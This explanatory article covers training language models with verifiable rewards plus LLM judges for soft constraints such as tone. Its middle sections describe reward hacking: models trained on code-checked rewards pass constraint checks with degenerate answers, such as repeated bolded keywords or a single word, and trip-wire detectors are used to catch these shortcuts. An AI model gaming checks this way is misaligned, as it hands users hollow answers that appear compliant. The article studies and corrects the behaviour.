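# Using LLM judges to extend verifiable-reward training to soft constraints

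## Constraints, verifiable rewards and LLM judges

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method suits instructions such as "use fewer than 120 words" and mathematics problems with known answers. It cannot directly handle instructions about tone, style or suitability for a reader, because no program can reliably tell, for example, whether a letter sounds apologetic. Developers have extended RLVR to such instructions by asking a second language model to judge the answer and using its verdict as the reward.

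Everyday prompts often mix both kinds of instruction. Suppose a shop gives a model this prompt: "Write a reply to a customer whose new router has stopped working. Keep it under 120 words and use the word 'refund'. The reply should be apologetic in tone, free of blame, and clear to a reader without technical knowledge."

The reply to the customer is the *request*, the task itself. The other five conditions are *constraints*, which the answer must meet as well. The word limit and the required word are *hard constraints*: a few lines of code can count words and search for "refund". The apologetic tone, the absence of blame and the clarity are *soft constraints*, since deciding whether a reply meets them takes a judgement about meaning. The sentence "The router would still be working if the firmware had been updated" puts the blame on the customer without using "fault", "blame" or any other word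 that a program might look for. (It also fails on clarity, for anyone who has never heard of firmware.)

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *VERIF*, between constraints that simple rules can verify and those that need semantic judgement. "Hard" and "soft" therefore describe how a constraint is checked, not how much it matters. The shop may well object more to a reply that insults the customer than to one of 125 words.

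### The reward and the penalty

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave RLVR its name. The model in training, called the *policy*, receives a prompt and samples an answer, choosing its words partly at random so that two attempts at the same prompt differ. A checking function reads the answer and returns a reward. An update then changes the policy's parameters so as to maximise

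E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The check v(x, y) returns a fixed reward if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The second term is a penalty, weighted by β. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that π₀ would hardly ever have produced. The policy is therefore trained to pass as many checks as possible while staying close to the starting model.

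If the reward for the customer-reply prompt came from the two code checks alone, a reply consisting of the single word "refund" would earn full marks. The KL penalty discourages that reply because the starting model would almost never produce it. Some training methods don't use the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves the KL term out of its objective.

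### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy prompt almost every answer earns it, and on a difficult prompt it marks something worth reinforcing. The training algorithm needs a baseline. Lambert and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains an extra network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a good deal of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does away with the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. The *advantage* of answer i is

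Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is that answer's reward. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the customer, and each reply earns 1 if it passes both code checks and 0 otherwise.

| Rewards of the four replies | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
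|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(The standard deviations here divide by four. Some implementations divide by three, which makes the non-zero advantages a little smaller.)

In the last two rows every reward equals the mean, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so the advantages are 0. Such a group provides no training signal about the task, whether all four replies were excellent or all four were hopeless. If the objective includes a KL penalty, only the penalty contributes to the group's gradient, and it moves the policy back towards its starting point.

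Groups of this kind are common. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that on difficult reasoning problems most sampled answers earn 0, which leaves little guidance within the group. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Replay Failures as Successes* that prompts with many constraints have the same problem, because a weak model seldom meets every constraint at once. As a rough example, if a policy meets each of the five constraints in the customer-reply prompt 60% of the time, independently, about 8% of its replies meet all five. If only complete success is rewarded, a group of four replies would contain no success about 72% of the time. With 16 replies, the number that Peng and colleagues sample per prompt, this falls to about 27%. With 64, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, it is under 1%, but the policy has to generate 64 replies for each prompt.

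The formula has other consequences that matter when rewards come from a source less reliable than a word count. Multiplying every reward in a group by ten doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation also grows tenfold. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them either, so when the reward is an average over constraints, a constraint that every answer meets has no effect. Rare successes get large advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of GRPO that arises when nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. One success among 64 answers has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. A bad answer mistakenly given a reward of 1, in a group where every other answer earned 0, gets the same advantage as a real success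 would.

The update also doesn't distinguish between the good and bad parts of an answer. When *DeepSeekMath* scores whole answers, its form of GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the advantage of the answer it belongs to. The algorithm multiplies that advantage by the ratio between the token's new and old probabilities, and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1 to discourage large policy changes from a single batch. If a reply fails because of one accusing sentence, the good apology before it receives the same advantage as the accusation. The difference emerges only over many groups, as apologies turn up in successful replies and accusations in failed ones.

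### Putting a language model in place of the check

The advantage formula does not depend on where the reward comes from. In *DeepSeekMath*, the rewards came from a *reward model*, a network trained to score each answer. A developer can therefore keep using code to check hard constraints and use a language model to judge the soft constraints that code cannot check. Zhang and colleagues define a function that takes a single constraint and returns 0 or 1, using a rule if the constraint is hard and a language model if it is soft.

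An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to decide whether, or how well, an answer meets a constraint or request. For the shop's prompt, the judge might receive the request, the reply and the question "Is the tone of this reply apologetic? Answer yes or no."

The term "LLM judge" comes from chatbot evaluation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described judges that compare two answers and pick the better one, and judges that score one answer alone. In either case, the prompt can include a reference solution. For training, the choice between comparing and scoring depends partly on the number of judgments needed, since a group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs but needs only 16 separate scores. However, a judge that scores answers separately may miss a subtle difference that a direct comparison would reveal, and Zheng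 and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

They found that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. This encouraging result helps explain why the practice spread. But the people in that study were choosing which of two answers was better overall, so the agreement is at best indirect evidence that a judge can tell whether a particular reply is free of blame.

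Researchers used feedback from models as a training signal before the term RLVR existed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle, such as one beginning "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The model's probabilities for options A and B became the label for that pair. They drew the principle for each comparison at random from a set of 16 and produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, to which they added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then trained a preference model (another term for a reward model) on the combined data, and its scores, rather than the verdicts themselves, served as rewards during reinforcement learning. They also expected that the same approach could change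 a model's writing style or tone, which would mean teaching it soft constraints.

A prompted judge removes the need for an intermediate model. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, evaluates reward models separately from prompted judges, and the difference matters considerably for training. A reward model usually learns its standard of a good answer from many comparisons between answers, and that standard lies in its parameters, where nobody can read it. A prompted judge works from a criterion written in plain words. If the shop decides that its replies should sound formal rather than apologetic, the developer edits a sentence in the judge's prompt, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons and retraining. The judge may still apply the criterion badly, but someone can check the verdict against the criterion and disagree.

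### Tests of constraint following

Research on measuring how well models follow constraints had already made the same distinction between constraints a program can check and those that need a human or model judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark, which uses only the first kind, hard constraints. The paper explains that for an instruction such as "write with a funny tone", the standard is unclear, human raters are slow and expensive, and a judge model may be wrong. IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, including word counts, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, output in the JSON data format, and no commas. For each type, a small program checks the response and returns true or false.

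Even these programs can give wrong results. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the last sentence in bold has complied, but a simple text match fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. They therefore report a *strict* score and a *loose* one. The loose score runs each check on eight versions of the answer, the original and seven with the formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed in various combinations, and counts the instruction as followed if any version passes. This can let through answers that break the instruction, since one over its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. The two scores were close for GPT-4, which in November 2023 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

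*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers constraints that IFEval leaves out. Its 820 instructions include constraints of content, situation, style, format and example, added one at a time, up to five. An instruction with two added constraints might be to explain, in the style of Shakespeare and with a touch of humour, how the US states got their names. Programs check the closed-ended tasks and a GPT-4 judge checks the open-ended ones. The judge's prompt includes each successive version of the instruction, with directions to identify each added constraint, decide whether the answer meets it, and finish with a list of YES or NO. Later tests rely on judges even more. CFBench, a benchmark of real-world Chinese prompts, relies mainly on a judge working through a *checklist*, a list of yes-or-no items written for one prompt, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026).

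FollowBench reports a "hard satisfaction rate", the share of instructions whose constraints are all met, and a "soft satisfaction rate", the average share of constraints met. Neither name refers to hard or soft constraints in the sense used here. GPT-4's hard satisfaction rate fell from 84.7% with one added constraint to 61.9% with five. GPT-4 was also the judge, which is a slight concern because Zheng and colleagues had seen signs, on too little data to be sure, that some judges favour their own answers.

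Jiang and colleagues checked the judge against labels from three experts on 100 cases. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts 88% of the time, and the experts agreed among themselves 85% of the time. Agreement between the judge and the majority dropped to 79% when the prompt no longer showed how the instruction had grown. It fell to 67% with a standard prompt for rating overall quality from 0 to 10, where any score above 5 counted as meeting all the constraints. The sample is small and the threshold is crude, but the 21-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. It suggests that a judge's rating of overall quality is a poor guide to whether a reply meets constraints such as being apologetic, blameless and clear.

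## What code-checked rewards leave out

Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR to instruction following with a reward computed entirely by code. They built Tülu 3 by training Meta's Llama 3.1 models in stages. The models first learned to imitate example answers, in supervised fine-tuning, and then learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, in direct preference optimization (DPO). RLVR came last and used a pass-or-fail reward on three kinds of prompt: grade-school mathematics, harder mathematics, and requests with IFEval-style constraints.

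Tülu 3 used a judge at the DPO stage, but not in the RLVR reward. The judge rated candidate answers, some from the model in training and some from other models, and those ratings determined which answer in a pair counted as better. The RLVR reward covered only hard constraints, as Peng and colleagues note in *VERIF*. The judge's ratings might have taught the model something about tone before RLVR, but nothing in the RLVR reward would preserve it.

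The 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.8% on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning, 81.1% after DPO and 82.4% after RLVR. RLVR added only 1.3 points, even though IFEval measures exactly what code can check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain from RLVR, reaching 92.2% from the same DPO model. Its recipe, IF-RLVR, uses GRPO, attaches several constraints to a prompt, and adds 29 new constraint types to IFEval's 25.

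They also suspected that models were learning IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than learning to follow constraints in general. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 types that appear in neither IFEval nor their training data, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The finished Tülu 3 model scored 28.9% on it, and their own model scored 44.6%. Code-checked rewards can clearly teach hard constraints, including some the model has never practised, but they work less well for the rest of the prompt.

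### Code cannot read meaning

Before training any models, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot for *VERIF* to compare code and judges as checkers. The checker saw an instruction and two answers, and had to pick the answer that followed the instruction better. The pairs came from earlier work by members of the same team. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write eight answers to each of 444 instructions, every one with three to five constraints. They then paired an answer that met all the constraints with one that broke at least one. (They called this collection IFBench too, but it has nothing to do with Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark.)

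The pilot's results are split between pairs where the worse answer broke only hard constraints and pairs where it broke only soft ones. In the code-only condition, a model wrote a program to check every constraint, including the soft ones. One of the two judges, QwQ-32B, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before giving its verdict. The other, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is larger but wasn't trained to reason this way.

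| Checker | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct alone | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The 13.2% score is far below the 50% that random guessing would give, probably because of ties. If two replies to the shop's customer both stay under 120 words and both contain "refund", a program gives them the same score, even if one apologises and the other blames the customer. *VERIF* doesn't state a rule for ties, but a score this far below chance makes sense only if a tie counts as an error. So on soft constraints, code mostly gave both answers the same score, rather than scoring the wrong one higher.

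The same rule makes the judge look worse than random guessing, which it probably isn't. If all of QwQ-32B's errors on soft constraints were ties, breaking them at random would raise its accuracy to about 74%. On the same assumption, code would reach about 57%. Both figures are upper limits, since some of the errors may have been real preferences for the worse answer.

Even so, 48.1% is low for a source of reward. In just over half of the pairs that differed only on soft constraints, this judge either scored the two answers equally, which gives GRPO no signal to favor the better one, or scored the worse one higher. Incorrect labels may explain some of these failures. An automated check decided which answers met all the constraints, and for style and content it presumably relied on a model's judgement too.

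The judges did badly on hard constraints because they are poor at counting. QwQ-32B's accuracy was especially low on keywords and length, which a short program can check almost perfectly. Using code for these constraints and the judge for soft ones gave the best overall result in the pilot, and Peng and colleagues used the same split for training.

### Passing the check without answering the request

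A program that checks constraints perfectly can still reward a useless answer, because it doesn't check whether the answer fulfills the request. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets. The program checks only for the brackets, so a model can pass by writing just the word "title" between them.

Pyatkin and colleagues show such an answer from a model trained on code-checked rewards. The prompt was a mathematics problem about a flower shop that wants to cut its prices to raise its profit. The answer had to contain at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model printed the five keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned the flowers.

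Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint conflicts with the request. Another of their examples is a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, and a good recipe under that rule may not exist. To measure the broader effect of training, they removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer handled the rest of the request. The model scored higher before IF-RLVR than after it, on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, the win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

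They tried to repair this by adding a reward model. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score for the answer, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose a prompt has one constraint and its check is worth 1. A good answer that passes earns 2, a bad answer that passes earns 0.5, and any answer that fails earns 0. In a group of four with rewards 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, the bad answer that passed is below the mean of 0.625, so GRPO makes it slightly less likely. With code alone, it would have had the same positive advantage as the good answer.

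The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6%, but the gain in constraint following shrank. The IFEval score was 86.1%, still five points above the starting model. The IFBench score was about 30%, compared with 25.5% before training and 44.6% with code alone, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints disappeared. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as scoring slightly lower on instruction following, which seems to understate the loss. The two runs also differed in length and in the number of answers per prompt, so the reward model may not account for the whole loss.

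Guo and colleagues object that this remedy trades one ability for another, as does Lambert and colleagues' practice of stopping training once general abilities start to decline. Guo and colleagues instead use *IntentCheck*, in which a judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, works out what the user actually wants and decides whether the answer provides it. The reward is 1 only if the answer passes IntentCheck, every code check and every soft constraint that the same judge assesses. A reply consisting of the word "refund" would earn 0, even if it met every hard constraint.

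Such a strict reward could easily leave a group with no successful answers, so Guo and colleagues selected prompts by difficulty. One model kept adding constraints to a prompt while another tried to answer it, and the prompt was kept only if the share of successful attempts fell within a set range. After training on the resulting 3,625 prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 79.5% to 87.4% on IFEval and from 62.6% to 66.8% on FollowBench, while its average on general abilities barely changed.

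They also measured how often the model took shortcuts, using trap prompts, or "trip wires", that tempt it to copy a placeholder, pad a list with empty entries, repeat a word to reach a count, or copy section markers without writing the sections. A program looks for those patterns in the answers. They kept the results out of the reward because a policy could otherwise learn to avoid the detector without giving up the shortcuts. IntentCheck roughly halved the share of trap prompts on which the model took a shortcut, from 14.53% to 7.60%. The true rates may be higher, because trip wires only detect shortcuts that somebody anticipated.

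### How much quality models give up

The most thorough study of this problem is *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which scores every answer on two measures. *Constraint satisfaction* is the percentage of IFBench prompts whose answers pass all the code checks. *Response quality* is a judge's rating, from 1 to 10, of how well the answer serves the request apart from its constraints.

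Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the answers of released frontier models, and the models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. Every model did well when it received the request without the constraints, so the weaker answers did not come from a lack of ability. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro earned 9.33 for its explanation when given one request alone. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and earned 2.00. IFBench counts that answer as a success. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

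A correlation between models could have many causes, so Yoon and colleagues also compared versions of the same model from before and after RLVR. They examined three pairs of released checkpoints from Olmo 3, a family of open models. In all three, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Olmo 3's training also included other tasks, some of which used a judge's score as the reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code checks either.

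Across five set-ups trained with IF-RLVR, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every set-up. Four of the set-ups used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without its thinking mode (in which the model reasons before it answers). The fifth used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO. The training data consisted of 95,373 prompts with one to five hard constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints met.

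Quality fell most on prompts with constraints on individual words, where the starting models had the most to learn, and answers to those prompts became much shorter. One prompt asked what a Python function does and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. The original model gave a short, sensible explanation that met the constraint. After IF-RLVR, the model answered only "config". Quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts whose constraints the model could already satisfy before training, so the difficulty of meeting constraints doesn't fully explain the decline.

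GPT-5.6 Sol scored response quality in these runs, so the evidence that code checks overlook bad answers depends on a language model's scores. With a different judge, the measured fall in quality might be one point or two rather than one and a half. A different judge seems very unlikely to reverse the result, because answers like "config" were counted as successes.

### Repairing the reward without a judge

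Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what the code-checked reward omits. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the answer given the whole prompt. The denominator doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high when the answer meets the constraints, and the code checks serve as a proxy for it. The second is high when the answer is a likely response to the request alone, and the IF-RLVR reward has no equivalent. The one-word reply "refund" gets a perfect score on the first term, but hardly anyone asked to write to a customer about a broken router would produce it.

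A language model can estimate the second term, since it assigns a probability to every token it reads. Yoon and colleagues take the frozen starting model, show it the request without the constraints, and average the log-probability of the answer's tokens:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The averaging matters a good deal. The log-probability of a whole answer is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, so a one-word reply could beat a full letter simply by being short.

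Adding this likelihood to the reward makes responses worse. When the smallest Qwen3 model was trained with a bonus that grew with ℓ, the average ℓ of its answers rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which means that the typical probability of a token rose from about 22% to about 51%. Response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in them dropped from 0.713 to 0.177.

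Their solution, *CALIF* (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a likelihood within a range. Before training starts, the frozen model writes one answer to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The average log-likelihoods of these two answers, both measured against the request alone, are ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints that an answer meets and ℓ is its own average log-likelihood, its reward is

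- v if ℓ < ℓ₀
- v + α if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0 (an answer in this range with v = 0 gets nothing)
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

The bonus α is 0.1. An answer earns it by being at least as natural a response to the request as the starting model's constrained answer. Above ℓ₁ the answer is more predictable than the model's own unconstrained reply, which suggests repetition, so it loses everything. (In the odd case where ℓ₀ is greater than ℓ₁, there is no bonus range, and only the cut-off at ℓ₁ applies.)

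The table applies this to four replies to the shop's customer. Code checks two constraints, the word limit and "refund". The likelihoods are invented, with ℓ₀ = −1.6 and ℓ₁ = −1.1.

| Reply | v | ℓ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full apology, within the limit | 1 | −1.3 | 1.1 | +0.98 |
| "refund" and nothing else | 1 | −6.0 | 1.0 | +0.75 |
| Full apology, 125 words | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −0.17 |
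| One sentence repeated until the limit | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.56 |

The one-word reply still does well here, and much better than a good letter that is five words too long. The bonus is decisive only when the replies tie on the constraints. If all four passed both checks and two earned the bonus, the rewards would be 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. GRPO would turn these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, whereas with code checks alone all four advantages would be zero. Because GRPO rescales every group, the size of the bonus may not matter much. This fits the paper's finding that, on the smallest model, values of α from 0.001 to 1 all improved constraint satisfaction without reducing response quality.

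Averaged over the five set-ups, CALIF kept the quality of the answers and a little over two-fifths of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

| | Before training | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| Response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |

Yoon and colleagues also looked at prompts where the original model had failed the checks and the trained one passed. Response quality on these fell by 2.05 points under IF-RLVR and by 0.28 under CALIF. This comparison somewhat favors CALIF, because it solved fewer new prompts and these were probably the easier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the two methods' answers directly, judging each pair in both orders, and CALIF beat IF-RLVR 78% of the time, counting ties as half.

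Both limits of the range were necessary. Removing the lower limit reduced the smallest model's response quality to 2.16, the same as under IF-RLVR, and removing the upper limit reduced it to 3.51. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps a model closer to its original behavior, could not replace the range. With a penalty strong enough to restore quality to its starting value, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, compared with 28.78 under CALIF.

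The most direct evidence on soft constraints comes from three benchmarks whose criteria go well beyond code checks: FollowBench, AdvancedIF (which uses criteria written by experts) and ComplexBench (which combines constraints in sequences and conditions). CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR in only 14. CALIF also raised ComplexBench's separate score for constraints on meaning in all five set-ups, by 1.4 to 4.0 points, while IF-RLVR lowered it in all five. Training on hard constraints alone can therefore make a model better at soft ones, provided that it doesn't ruin the model's answers.

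### CALIF against a judge

If a likelihood bonus can keep the model from neglecting the request, a judge may be unnecessary. Yoon and colleagues tested this by replacing the likelihood bonus with one based on a judge's ratings. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and an answer received the same 0.1 bonus if it met at least one constraint and its rating was above that judge's average. One version used the starting model as its own judge, and the other used a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

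CALIF had the best result on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. These are five of the eleven:

| Measure | Tülu 3 8B: CALIF | Self-judge | Stronger judge | Qwen3-4B: CALIF | Self-judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, constraint satisfaction | 29.78 | 28.11 | 26.89 | 43.33 | 39.33 | 41.00 |
| IFBench, response quality | 5.23 | 4.64 | 5.43 | 4.95 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
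| AdvancedIF, all criteria met | 32.92 | 30.18 | 28.94 | 46.19 | 44.20 | 46.93 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 67.88 | 60.28 | 63.26 | 70.35 | 69.96 | 66.05 |
| ComplexBench, constraints on meaning | 64.76 | 62.12 | 60.48 | 70.21 | 68.21 | 69.30 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a judge is not always needed. For Tülu 3 8B the margins are wide, and both judge rewards left the model below its starting score of 65.27 on FollowBench. For Qwen3-4B several differences are too small to mean much. Training with the stronger judge gave the best response quality for both models, as expected, because that judge used the same prompt in training as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the evaluation. CALIF also needs no extra model, because GRPO with a KL penalty already keeps the frozen model in memory.

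But the judge in this experiment gave only a single rating for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity together. Jiang and colleagues' check of FollowBench's judge had suggested that an overall rating is a poor way to tell whether an answer meets particular constraints. The judge did not separately assess whether a reply was apologetic or free of blame, and the training prompts, which were built around hard constraints, included few requirements of that kind. The comparison shows that a developer can keep a model's answers relevant and substantial without a judge, but teaching the model a tone it doesn't already have is a different task.

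CALIF could partly account for tone if the developer treated the soft constraints as part of the request. The frozen model would then estimate each reply's likelihood given "apologetic in tone, free of blame", and it should assign a lower likelihood to a reply that blamed the customer. But the bonus would still depend on how the frozen model itself tends to write. If it tends to sound defensive when a shop asks it to apologise, its defensive replies set both ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, and a sincere apology might fall below that range and earn no bonus.

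## Writing prompts whose soft constraints can be judged

A judge can only assess a condition that someone has put into words. The shop's prompt asks for a reply that is "apologetic in tone, free of blame", and a developer can turn each phrase into a question for the judge. Most prompts in existing training sets state only hard conditions or none at all. Someone therefore has to write soft constraints for thousands of prompts before training starts, and in practice a language model writes most of them.

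One way to get criteria that a judge can check is to take an existing answer, list conditions it happens to meet, and add them to the prompt. The other is to leave the prompt unchanged and write a checklist of what a good answer would need.

### RECAST, step by step

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the first approach in *RECAST*. (A different team wrote IFDECORATOR, whose first author is also called Guo.) *RECAST* starts from Tülu 3 Persona IF, a set of about 30,000 prompts with answers. To make the prompts, Lambert and colleagues gave a language model a description of a person, an example instruction and one or more of IFEval's hard constraints, and asked for an instruction that this person might give. Any soft constraints in the prompts are therefore there by accident. *RECAST* describes its material as "real-world", which is an overstatement because a model invented the prompts.

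The paper's appendix has a small example for one stage of the process: the prompt "Summarize the text in 300 words", two constraints, and the rewritten prompt that should result. The earlier stages are easy to reconstruct if the original answer, or *seed answer*, was a sober summary of 310 words. (That answer is invented. The prompt, the constraints and the rewritten prompt are the paper's.)

First, nine small programs search the seed answer for properties that code can check: length, format, language, keywords, opening words, closing words, all capitals, all lower case, and the absence of commas. When a program finds one, it fills in a template to turn the property into a constraint. An answer in JSON leads to "Format your answer as valid 'json'", and the 310-word summary could lead to "200–400 words", the first of the example's two constraints.

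To find soft constraints, a language model then reads the seed answer and decides which of ten categories apply: tone, emotion, style, factuality, helpfulness, examples, background information, role playing, topic and situation. A second prompt has the model write concrete constraints in each of those categories, phrased as commands. For the summary, the model might propose a professional tone, the example's second constraint. The second prompt includes the mostly untrue claim that the answer was written under constraints of these categories, and it has no option for the model to reply that a category yields no constraints.

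Some of the proposed constraints will be wrong, so a model checks each one against the seed answer and removes those the answer doesn't meet. This left 355,751 constraints, about 12 for each prompt in the finished dataset.

Next, a model picks the constraints that suit the prompt and don't contradict one another. Four models (GPT-4o, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-Pro) each rewrite the prompt to include them, leaving out any that the prompt already covers. The example becomes "Summarize the text in 300 words using a professional tone". The range of 200–400 words doesn't appear, because 300 already lies within it. But if that range stays on the list of constraints to verify, a summary of 390 words will pass, although the user asked for 300.

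The same four models then rank the four versions for clarity and fluency, and a Borda count determines the winner. Each version earns points for its place in each ranking, say three for first, two for second, one for third and none for last. A version that every model ranks second (eight points) therefore beats one that two models rank first and two rank last (six points).

Finally, the four models write new answers to the winning prompt and vote on those too. Guo, Liu and colleagues use these answers for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes its own.

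The resulting dataset has 29,939 prompts with an average of 13.4 constraints each, 8.6 soft and 4.8 hard. Nearly four-fifths of the prompts have at least ten constraints, and the longest list has more than 30. Style and background information are among the most common categories of soft constraint, while emotion, role playing and situation are the rarest.

Guo, Liu and colleagues put the cost at about $175, or 0.6 cents per prompt: $70 for proposing soft constraints, $85 for rewriting the prompts and $20 for the voting. The programs that find hard constraints cost nothing to run. The breakdown omits the cost of writing four new answers to every prompt, so the full dataset must have cost more, but $175 is probably about right for a developer who only wants prompts for reinforcement learning.

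### The human checks on RECAST

Human experts repeated three kinds of decision that the models had made. They chose the same rewritten prompt as the models in 94.6% of cases and the same new answer in 95.7%, and they agreed with the models' filtering of soft constraints in 90.1%. The last figure matters most for training, because Guo, Liu and colleagues later cite it as evidence that their judges are reliable enough to supply rewards.

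It is weak evidence for that. According to the appendix, the experts looked at constraints that the filter had rejected, and 90.1% is how often they agreed that the seed answer broke them. (The main text speaks more loosely of randomly selected pairs of constraints and answers.) The constraints that ended up in the prompts are the ones that the filter accepted, and a filter can be right about its rejections while accepting a great deal that it shouldn't. Suppose a model proposes 100 constraints and the seed answer breaks 20 of them. Both of these filters would score 90%:

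| | Rejected | Rejected correctly | Accepted | Accepted by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 20 | 18 | 80 | 2 (2.5%) |
| Lenient filter | 10 | 9 | 90 | 11 (12.2%) |

A *false positive* occurs when the judge marks a constraint as met but the answer breaks it. This is the error that would reward a bad answer during training, and the 90.1% figure doesn't measure it.

The filter's task was also easier than a judge's task in training. It checked finished answers against constraints that another model had derived from those same answers, so most of the constraints were presumably met. A policy in training produces answers that are rambling, half-apologetic or, later on, shaped by whatever the judge has rewarded. Agreement on the finished answers may not carry over to these.

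It isn't clear which model the experts checked. The appendix names GPT-4o as the filter where it reports the human evaluation, but DeepSeek-V3 where it lists the models used at each stage. One of these may be a mistake, or the 90.1% may be for a model that didn't filter the released dataset. The paper also doesn't state how many constraints the experts examined.

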